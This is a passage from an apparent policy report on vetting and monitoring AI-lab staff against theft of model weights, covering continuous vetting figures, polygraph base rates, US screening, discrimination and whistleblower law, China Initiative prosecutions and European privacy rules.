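Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. Jones explains in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that an actionable alert is new information that somebody has to review, not a finding of wrongdoing. Jones also points out that the rate covers everyone enrolled, including public trust staff who face fewer checks, and that the government has not published a separate rate for people with clearances.

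At the hypothetical lab of 5,000 people, this rate would mean about 226 alerts a year. Even if each alert concerned a different person and all five thieves were flagged, only 2.2 percent of the alerts would point to a thief. The real share would probably be much lower. Snowden and Teixeira both held clearances, and neither had to commit a recordable crime or run up debts before copying documents.

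The council also reports that continuous vetting identifies problem behavior about three years earlier in high-risk jobs and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. ClearanceJobs puts the difference more exactly at two years and seven months for Top Secret holders and seven years and one month for Secret holders.

Most of this gain comes from checking more often. If investigations are five years apart and problems are equally likely to arise at any point between them, a problem goes undetected for two and a half years on average. That is almost exactly the improvement for Top Secret holders. The same reasoning gives five years for a ten-year cycle, so the Secret figure is higher than expected, perhaps because many reinvestigations ran late. The gain is real, but any daily record check would achieve something similar. The gain applies only to problems that leave a record, such as a drunk-driving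 arrest or an unpaid tax bill, and the average doesn't measure how many spies the system misses.

Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes a case in which an alert revealed a warrant for attempted murder over an incident the day before. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. Few employers would want to wait that long to find out, even though attempted murder is a poor predictor of whether someone will steal secrets.

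Alert totals are harder to interpret. Jones cites GAO figures showing that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in mid-2025. By Jones's reading of an official chart, they peaked near 125,000 and then fell to about 50,000 at the end of 2025. The council offers no explanation. In 2024 it attributed an earlier rise to a large batch of investigative files, adjustments to data sources and more reporting by employees and security managers. A fall of more than half in one quarter is more likely to have a similar cause than to reflect a sudden improvement in people's conduct.

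Investigative work can grow even when the number of alerts falls. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, the number awaiting further investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000.

The most important number, the share of alerts that turn out to involve someone misusing their access, is still missing. Contractors have asked DCSA for more basic information about what kinds of alerts it generates and how long it takes to resolve them, ClearanceJobs reports. They have about 984,000 people enrolled in continuous vetting. One contractor's representative said that unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves into new jobs, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*.

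### Polygraphs, personality tests and integrity tests

Some government agencies also use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the scientific evidence on how well the polygraph works, with particular attention to staff screening.

The council illustrated the problem with an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90 (the same measure as a software detector's AUC), which it described as better than anyone should expect from a polygraph in practice. The examiner can fail people readily to catch most spies, or fail only the clearest cases to spare loyal employees.

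| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (easy to fail) | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Strict (hard to fail) | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 8 |

With the strict threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly but clears eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for employee screening at federal agencies.

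This illustration uses the same base rate as the invented lab. The lenient test would need a false-positive rate 200 times lower, while still catching eight of the ten spies, for half of the people who failed it to be spies. The review is more than 20 years old, but the same arithmetic applies to any newer lie detector.

The evidence behind the assumed accuracy was also weak. The National Research Council used 57 studies, mostly of low quality, and all of them tested people about a specific incident, such as a staged theft. Only four then asked the broad questions typical of screening. Its plots of 52 laboratory datasets include curves with accuracy indexes of 0.81 and 0.91, but the volunteers had little to lose and no training in beating the test, which a real spy has every reason to practice. An honest person may also struggle to answer whether they have ever revealed classified information,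 which is a much less clear question than "Did you take the file home yesterday?"

A truthful person can show the same bodily responses as a liar, for instance because they fear the examiner won't believe them. The council cited evidence that this may happen to truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups or whom others already believe to be guilty. An engineer who knows that colleagues suspect people from their country of spying might therefore be more likely to fail the test while telling the truth.

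The council still thought polygraphs probably had some use in deterring people and prompting confessions. These effects depend on staff believing in the test, whatever its accuracy. But managers may believe in it too and relax other precautions, which helps a spy who passes. The council advised agencies that keep the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason for further investigation. The Energy Department later cut the number of employees covered by its program from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

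Narrowing the program spares many people, but it doesn't make each result more reliable unless the smaller group contains a higher share of thieves. Suppose the invented lab tested only the 20 people who may copy the weights. At the lenient threshold, about three innocent people would fail in each round of testing. If the base rate among them were still one in 1,000, the chance that the group contained no thief would be 98 percent.

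Questionnaires are cheaper. Integrity tests ask about a person's attitudes to theft and rule-breaking, and personality tests measure traits such as conscientiousness. Employers can check the results against problems common enough to study, such as absence or petty theft, but theft of trade secrets is far too rare for that. Suppose a lab flags the worst-scoring 10 percent of applicants, and 30 percent of future thieves fall into that group. The likelihood ratio is about 3, so a bad score raises the probability of theft from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000. An applicant who plans to steal also has a reason to give honest-sounding answers.

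### What US law lets a private lab do

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that applicants or employees take a lie detector test for screening. Some federal agencies may test their contractors' staff, so an engineer on a classified project could still face one.

Under another exception in the act, a company that has suffered a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to what went missing and the company explains in writing why it reasonably suspects that person. It can't dismiss anyone on the test result alone. The exception fits the evidence fairly well, because the National Research Council found that polygraphs perform well above chance on specific incidents, and suspicion raises the base rate. In the earlier example of a hidden recorder, ten people near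 the room each had a 1 in 10 chance of having planted it. Failing the council's lenient test would raise that chance to 36 percent, compared with half a percent for a randomly chosen employee who failed the same test.

Background checks are legal, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates them when an outside company prepares the report. The act covers criminal and employment records as well as credit. The employer must tell the applicant about the check in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights, which gives the applicant a chance to point out errors, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name.

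California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, has its own law for reports that investigate a person's character and way of life. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written permission and offer the person a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a candidate. Sharing it would indeed show a real agent what the investigators knew, but it would also let an innocent candidate correct mistakes, and with a low base rate of agents nearly all candidates are innocent.

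Discrimination law restricts what a lab may do with the answers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from treating people worse because of their national origin. It has an exception for jobs with security requirements imposed by a federal statute or executive order, but not for those imposed only by a lab's own policy. The Immigration and Nationality Act separately prohibits discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas don't have this second protection, though Title VII still covers them. A lab is in a much stronger legal position if it asks everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about foreign travel and business ties than if it asks only its Chinese staff.

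Export law can require a company to restrict an employee's work because of nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons under these rules, so export law does not justify hiring only citizens. For others, a company may need a license for each individual and must keep the person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Just Security notes that existing exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries but not of China, and that the policy under the stricter rules for military technology is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals.

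Vetting can't exempt employees from access restrictions based on nationality rather than conduct. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access worldwide and also shut out its own foreign-person employees, regardless of their background checks, until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

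### Whether NSPM-11 reaches vetting

About a week before the Commerce Department's letter, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it concerns how the military and the intelligence agencies buy and use AI. One paragraph is about protecting private companies' technology. It gives the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies that help secure the most advanced American AI.

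Those partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems, security research, better protection of data centers and technical support like that for defense contractors. Agencies may offer help with vetting, and companies may decline it. The memorandum neither requires labs to screen anyone nor entitles them to government checks, and it sets no standard for who should have access to weights.

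The administration's wording on help with vetting is only "may", so Just Security overstates it by calling it a "pledge". An agency could meet the deadline with a partnership that shares threat reports but doesn't vet any employees.

### The argument over clearances for lab staff

Supporters of clearance-like vetting argue that a lab may face a foreign intelligence service with years to place or recruit someone, and that commercial checks were never meant to find such a person. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed theft, as saying that Big Tech companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. Strider profits from this concern, but labs seem to share it, since OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

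Some former OpenAI employees also think the company was slow to take security seriously. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), they were not surprised when the company found a recorder in a conference room, and some staff had raised concerns about its practices before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This supports the case for better security in general more than the case for vetting, since a lab could respond to the same criticism by locking its conference rooms or sweeping them for devices.

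A better reason to involve the government is that it has information no lab can buy. Suppose a researcher once did paid work for a small consulting firm in Singapore. A commercial check would confirm that the firm exists, but an intelligence agency might know that it is a front for a foreign service. This evidence could have a very high likelihood ratio, because hardly any innocent researchers have worked for a known front, and it would be independent of the lab's own logs. But such evidence would be rare, and the check would miss any agent whose connections the government hasn't discovered.

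The main argument against clearances is that labs depend on people from abroad. Just Security cites a CSET estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated in another country. It also cites a tracker in which 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. A formal clearance requirement would exclude the many researchers who are not citizens. Some would presumably go to competitors abroad, and China recruits actively.

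Foreign origin is also a weak indicator. If 70 percent of a lab's researchers were born or educated abroad, the indicator's likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.4, even if every thief were among them. At a base rate of one in 1,000, it could raise the probability of theft only to 1 in 700. A lab that excluded this group would lose most of its researchers without knowing which of them, if any, was dangerous.

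Clearances are also slow. In late 2025, an initial Top Secret clearance took an average of 205 days and a Secret clearance 92, and Jones notes that both averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Labs replace their best models faster than that. The government mostly avoids the delay by letting people start after a preliminary check, but a lab that gave new hires access to weights that early would lose much of the protection. The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process. It doesn't say how many, and AI researchers, who have plenty of other offers, might be even less patient.

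Just Security proposes a compromise in which the depth of the check depends on what a person can access. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and be compared against government lists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether they can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire based on the clearance guidelines and undergo continuous vetting. A separate proposal, the SL5 Standard for AI Security, also recommends graduated vetting.

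The review of foreign contacts would follow an existing export rule, which covers regular travel to certain countries, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with their agents or nationals. This is much better than judging people by their citizenship. But almost every researcher from China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, including their parents, and visits them when possible. A phone call home is therefore almost useless as an indicator, while an undisclosed salary from a Chinese company is much more informative. Software cannot yet safely distinguish the two without human review. David Cattler, a former head of DCSA, told C4ISRNET (2026) that automated vetting tools should support human analysts, who assess "context and intent".

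Graduated vetting seems the most defensible of these options because it reserves the most intrusive checks for the people who could do the most damage. If 20 people at the hypothetical lab can copy the weights, those checks affect 0.4 percent of staff.

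## Costs to privacy, research and wrongly suspected staff

Most of the harm from screening and monitoring falls on people who would never steal anything. The invented lab's daily test wrongly flags about 1,100 people a year, but its software watches all 5,000 staff. Most of them experience some stress and a loss of privacy, while someone an investigator wrongly suspects can lose their job, savings and reputation.

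### Stress, trust and performance

Two groups of psychologists have pooled the research on electronic monitoring at work. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, and an early draft of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

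| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Rule-breaking and similar conduct | 0.09 | Not reported |
| Sense of invaded privacy | Not reported | 0.34 |

Most of these effects are small. If a company monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 percent of the monitored half reported above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of the others. With the draft's correlation of 0.34 for invaded privacy, the split would be about 64 to 36. But that correlation comes from only four samples, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

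Siegel and colleagues expected monitoring to improve performance, because that is a common reason for introducing it, but found no effect. Ravid and colleagues reported a small gain in core task performance in a draft, but their published version found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Some individual studies are more favorable, such as a field study described in *The Invisible Eye*, in which more frequent assessment was associated with better-quality calls. A security program can be worthwhile without raising productivity, but a lab shouldn't count on productivity gains to cover its cost.

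Monitored workers broke slightly more rules, according to their own or coworkers' reports. People who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may feel entitled to treat their employer badly in return, or companies with badly behaved staff may install more monitoring. The studies measured conduct such as wasting time online, which is very different from stealing model weights. Still, if monitoring raised the number of thieves at the invented lab from five to six, it would have to stop one theft in six just to offset the increase.

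The evidence on trust is weak. In Ravid and colleagues' draft, the average correlations of monitoring with fairness (−0.04) and commitment to the employer (−0.10) could easily be zero. Results varied widely between studies, perhaps because the kind of monitoring matters. Compared with unmonitored workers, monitored workers had slightly better attitudes when the purpose was administrative or safety-related (0.05) and worse attitudes when employers gave no purpose (−0.27). Each of these two figures comes from three samples, so the difference may be due to chance. Stress was higher with monitoring, whatever its purpose.

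Siegel and colleagues found larger drops in job satisfaction when monitoring set performance targets (−0.25) or gave workers feedback on their work (−0.31). An insider-risk program normally does neither, but a lab would lose this advantage if managers began using security logs in performance reviews.

These findings are hard to apply to AI researchers. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and field research on monitoring has concentrated on call centers. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The average correlation between monitoring and stress was zero in laboratory studies and 0.16 in field studies, so brief experiments may understate the effect of years of monitoring. The two reviews do not show whether monitored researchers read less of one another's code, avoid risky ideas or leave for a competitor.

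### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department's China Initiative gives better evidence of what happens when researchers come under suspicion. The department launched it in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. FBI Director Christopher Wray defended the program by warning that China used "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers and graduate students. In April 2021 he told Congress that the FBI had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases with links to the Chinese government, an increase of 1,300 percent over the previous few years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

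The threat was real, and Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) notes that some of the guilty verdicts involved clear espionage and technology theft. Others concerned what looked like minor administrative offenses. Over time, prosecutors brought more cases against academics who had allegedly failed to disclose ties to China, usually when applying for federal grants. The government had a reasonable interest in disclosure, because an agency that doesn't know about a scientist's second employer can't judge whether the scientist has promised the same work twice. But failing to disclose a tie on a grant application is poor evidence of theft.

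An MIT Technology Review analysis, cited by The Daily Northwestern (2025), counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative by December 2021. About three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction. Some of those cases may still have been awaiting trial or involved defendants who were abroad, so the figure doesn't show how many defendants were innocent. By September 2021, the department had prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions under the program and convicted only four.

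Two months earlier, prosecutors had dropped charges against five Chinese researchers at American universities. One was Juan Tang, a cancer researcher accused of lying on a visa application about service in China's military. WilmerHale's *DOJ’s “China Initiative” Falters* (2021) reports that prosecutors dropped her case days before trial, citing "recent developments".

Even if all 77 cases had come from Wray's 2,000 investigations, fewer than 4 percent of those investigations would have led to charges. Many of the others may have been justified, because counterintelligence agents often want to stop or watch a spy without going to court. But the public can't tell how many of the people investigated had done nothing wrong.

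About 90 percent of the cases involved people of Chinese descent, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. That alone does not prove bias, since many suspects in a program about theft for China would have ties there. The stronger evidence against the program is that so many investigations of possible spies ended in charges about paperwork. An investigator who looks hard enough at a busy professor's outside activities will probably find an omission in the paperwork, and a program that counts every omission as a success will overestimate how many spies it is catching.

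Some disclosure cases were sound. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to the FBI about his Chinese ties and failing to report income from a Chinese university on his tax returns. In other cases, courts rejected charges. A judge acquitted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of defrauding two federal agencies by hiding a part-time job at a Chinese university (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). An appeals court reversed his one remaining conviction, for a false statement, in July 2024.

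The Justice Department dropped the program's name in February 2022 after a review, and returned to its original emphasis on espionage and trade secrets. Prosecutors in two cases had already asked judges to forbid any mention of the name, because they expected defense lawyers to use it to win sympathy, according to ASEE Prism (2022).

### People wrongly charged

The program's best-known mistake was the prosecution of Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 with hiding several Chinese affiliations from the US Department of Energy, which was funding his research. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), they said he had been an "overseas expert" for the Chinese government, an adviser to a Chinese university and a scholarship council, a reviewer for China's main science foundation and a "strategic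 scientist" for a Chinese-owned company. They also said he had not disclosed a Chinese bank account and had accepted $19 million from American agencies.

That list is weaker evidence than it looks because its entries are far from independent. A prominent scientist with contacts in China is likely to receive several such invitations, so the affiliations may reflect little more than his reputation.

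On January 20, 2022, a judge dismissed all the charges against Chen at the prosecutors' request. The prosecutors acknowledged that he had not unlawfully concealed information from the government, according to the National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed*. Energy Department officials had told them that the department's application form did not require him to list the affiliations, which prosecutors could have asked about before they charged him.

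Two earlier cases show similar failures. In October 2014, federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Prosecutors accused her of illegally accessing information about the nation's dams and of covering up a meeting with a senior foreign official. An analyst would see unusual data access combined with an undisclosed foreign contact. But Chen's job was to forecast floods, so she had an ordinary reason to want information about dams.

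Prosecutors dropped the charges, but her employer still kept her from working, alleging that she was untrustworthy and lacked candor. In 2018 an administrative judge blamed the affair on "mishandling of the situation on a number of different levels". HSToday's review of the court documents suggests the likely causes were that officials focused on negative events, gave little weight to evidence in her favor, paid too little attention to their sources' credibility and did not consider more plausible explanations. A hub that follows up an alert could make any of these mistakes.

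In 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on charges of sharing American technology with China. Outside scientists then explained that investigators had mistaken the design he sent to Chinese colleagues for a restricted device. Prosecutors dropped the case four months before his court date. By then he had no savings, enormous legal bills and a damaged reputation. An AI lab is well placed to avoid this particular error because it employs people who can tell a secret training method from a published one.

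### Scientists nobody charged

Suspicion also affects people who only hear about such cases. In a 2021 survey of 1,949 scientists at American universities, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li found that about 51 percent of scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with about 12 percent of other scientists.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and published the results as *Caught in the Crossfire*. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, though many people who think about leaving never do. An advocacy group distributed the questionnaire, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

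Xie and colleagues used publication records to count more than 1,400 researchers of Chinese descent who moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, roughly a fifth more than the year before. Some may have left because of the pandemic or better offers in China. Ruixue Jia and colleagues made a more careful comparison, also using publication records. After the US National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, American life scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. This comparison rules out causes that affected all international work equally, but not other changes specific to China.

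The earlier estimate of $2 million for a wrongful suspension may therefore be much too low. Suppose 1,000 of the invented lab's 5,000 staff share the suspended researcher's background, and 2 percent of them leave because they think they could be next. The lab would lose 20 more people, none of whom it had accused of anything.

### How a whistleblower can look like a thief

An employee who plans to report a safety problem may collect documents from outside their own project, complain to managers, and contact a lawyer, journalist or regulator. Lists of insider-risk indicators include all three behaviors, as unusual access, disgruntlement and outside contacts. A log can't show whether someone is copying a test report to sell it or to give it to the authorities.

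Suppose the invented lab has ten whistleblowers in a year as well as its five thieves. Eight of the whistleblowers show all three signs, as do four of the thieves and 0.5 percent of the other staff, or about 25 people. If the lab investigates everyone with all three signs, about 11 percent of the people it investigates will be thieves and 22 percent will be whistleblowers. A thief would be more than 100 times as likely as an ordinary employee to show all three signs, but the lab would still find twice as many whistleblowers as thieves.

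OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Aschenbrenner says he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some leaders, then sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident a few weeks later. OpenAI's human resources department then gave him a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

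OpenAI fired him several months later. He says the immediate reason was a document about preparedness, safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI told him that a line in it about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028 was sensitive. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive, that the company had already published a similar timeline and that sharing drafts with outsiders was normal there. He also says OpenAI told him it fired him rather than warning him again because of the memo, and that a lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

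OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but a spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". She said the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the document and the company's internal records. By Aschenbrenner's own account, he sent the document outside the company, so an alert about it would have been correct in a narrow sense. Whether he broke a rule depends on what the document said and on what OpenAI let other employees share. A lab that keeps a record of how it treated similar cases could establish what other employees were allowed to share, and could more easily show that it had not singled out a critic.

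### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees for reporting serious dangers. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights. But the protection is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people it covers.

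The law, as published in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in a protected role who can investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations.

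Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This helps because employers' motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

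SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. An insider-risk team could easily break that anonymity. If only one employee opened both of the files that a report quotes, the team could use access logs to identify who wrote it in minutes. To keep the channel anonymous, a lab would have to forbid its analysts to run that search, and log the analysts' searches so that someone else can check.

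The law might not have helped Aschenbrenner. He would have had to show that managing critical safety incidents was part of his job and that weak security posed a catastrophic risk. The law permits disclosure to a person with authority over the employee, which probably includes a board member, but its list of permitted recipients does not include outside researchers.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, fits his memo much better. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities, including lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology. It would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could win back their job and double their lost pay.

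The bill is not law. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still in committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 organizations have written in support of it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment, which would also cover contractors, to the annual defense bill. But the Senate failed, by a vote of 50 to 46, to bring its version of the defense bill to the floor. By September, Congress was preparing to negotiate a final text that might draw only on the House bill and the Senate committee's version, according to POGO (2026), a government watchdog group. The amendment would then presumably survive only if the negotiators added it.

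*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress is also considering three broader bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. So SB 53 would probably remain in force if one of them passed.

### Privacy law in Europe and California

There are few technical limits on workplace monitoring. Michele Molè, a Dutch employment law researcher, told Scientific American that adding a monitoring app can be as easy as downloading Spotify. The main limits are legal, and they are stricter in Europe than in the United States.

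Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for collecting data on staff. Consent rarely works, because few employees feel free to refuse, so companies usually rely on a legitimate interest such as protecting trade secrets. They must tell staff what they collect and why, collect only what they need, and delete it once they no longer need it. They must also assess the risks in writing before starting any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, so a lab could not normally suspend an employee automatically because of a behavioral score.

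The leading court case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. A Romanian company dismissed an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, in 2007 for using a work messaging account for personal conversations. It had recorded his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée. Company rules banned personal use of its computers, but it was unclear whether anyone had warned him that the company might read his messages. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held, by 11 votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life.

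The court told national judges to ask several questions in such cases:

- Did the employer warn staff beforehand about the monitoring and its nature?
- How far did it go, and did it cover the content of messages or only their flow?
- Did the employer have a legitimate reason, and a stronger one for reading content?
- Could a less intrusive method have worked?
- What happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards were in place?

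Secret monitoring can be lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras at a supermarket that had good reason to suspect its staff of serious theft. The cameras ran for ten days and covered only the checkout area. By contrast, French authorities fined a real estate company that continuously recorded video and sound of its staff and tracked the time remote workers spent on certain websites, according to Isarta's *Workplace surveillance*.

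California has adopted some of the same ideas. Since 2023 its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has applied fully to the employees of large companies. Employers must tell employees what kinds of personal information they collect, why they collect it and how long they keep it. The collection and use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes. Employees can ask to see and correct their data, with exceptions. Unlike the GDPR, the law does not require a company to establish a legal basis before collecting data.

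An AI lab can easily give staff notice of monitoring. It can tell them that it logs transfers from the weight servers without revealing the threshold for an alert, and RAND wanted labs to announce such monitoring because it deters thieves. Keeping the monitoring proportionate is harder. A lab could start with records of which files moved where, and let analysts read messages only after a specific alert that those records can't explain. Recording every keystroke of 5,000 people to protect files that 50 can reach would be very difficult to defend in Europe.

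Limits on how long a lab keeps its logs can destroy evidence. Google didn't find Ding's uploads, which began in May 2022, until the end of December 2023. If it had deleted its logs after a year, it would have lost the evidence of roughly the first seven months. A lab could keep the logs of its most sensitive servers for several years and delete the rest much sooner.

### Whether a theft would cost staff more

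Supporters of monitoring can reply that a major theft would also hurt staff and research, and that modest monitoring might spare people worse treatment later. Employees who hold shares could lose money, and a government might respond with rules far more intrusive than the monitoring the lab had avoided. The government program that records keystrokes grew out of Manning's disclosures, and the export controls that shut out Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026 show how sweeping government rules can be.

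This is a good argument if monitoring prevents enough thefts. Suppose monitoring costs each employee the equivalent of $200 a year in stress and lost privacy, and prevents one theft in ten. If a theft costs $10 million, watching a thief saves $1 million on average, so monitoring is worthwhile if more than one employee in 5,000 is a thief. The invented lab's base rate of one in 1,000 is well above that threshold, but at a rate of one in 100,000, monitoring would cost 20 times as much as it saves.

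As with suspensions, a high enough estimate of the damage can justify almost any amount of monitoring, but a lab can usually choose to monitor only some of its staff. If most of the danger comes from the 50 people with direct access to the weights, monitoring only them would cost $10,000 a year by the same estimate, compared with $1 million for everyone. Monitoring the other 4,950 would be as good value per dollar only if it provided 99 percent of the total benefit.

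Averages also don't show how the harm is distributed. An extra $200 worth of irritation for each of 5,000 people equals $1 million of harm to one innocent engineer in total, but few people would consider the two equally fair. The lab can reduce that unfairness by spending some of its savings on careful investigations and on compensation for people it wrongly suspends.

### Safeguards for people under suspicion

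There is little direct evidence on which safeguards work in insider-risk programs, so a lab has to rely on related research and past mistakes.

The case for masking identities comes partly from forensic science. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five changed their conclusions. The experiment was tiny and tested the effect of background information rather than names, but an analyst who knows that a colleague is Chinese, or unpopular, may also read an ambiguous log differently.

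A lab could hide names, photographs and nationalities during the first review and show only the person's role, current projects and activity. An analyst at a small lab may still guess who it is, since few teams have two people with the same duties. The lab also has to stop hiding these details when an investigator needs to interview the person or check whether a foreign payment has an innocent explanation. Hiding them would not have helped Xi if the reviewer had still misunderstood the design he sent.

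Correcting that error required an independent review by someone who understood the technology. In Gang Chen's case, the agency that ran the grant program supplied the decisive information. Both reviews helped only after an arrest, but they could have been done before one. Before suspending anyone, a lab could ask an engineer from another team whether a file is sensitive, and ask the person responsible for a rule whether the employee broke it. The reviewer should not report to the manager whom the employee has criticized or to the analyst who raised the alert.

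Some protection also has to continue after a case closes. Sherry Chen's employer kept her from working even after prosecutors dropped the charges. A lab can confirm in writing that an employee was cleared, restore their access, and bar managers from using the closed inquiry in promotion decisions or as a reason to open another.

A right to respond would let an employee supply facts missing from the logs, such as a manager's verbal instruction to copy the files. It could also warn a thief, as Google's interview with Ding may have done. The lab can lower this risk by saving the logs and temporarily blocking large transfers before it asks for an explanation. An innocent researcher can keep working in the meantime.

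## Which insider-risk figures a lab can report, and what they show

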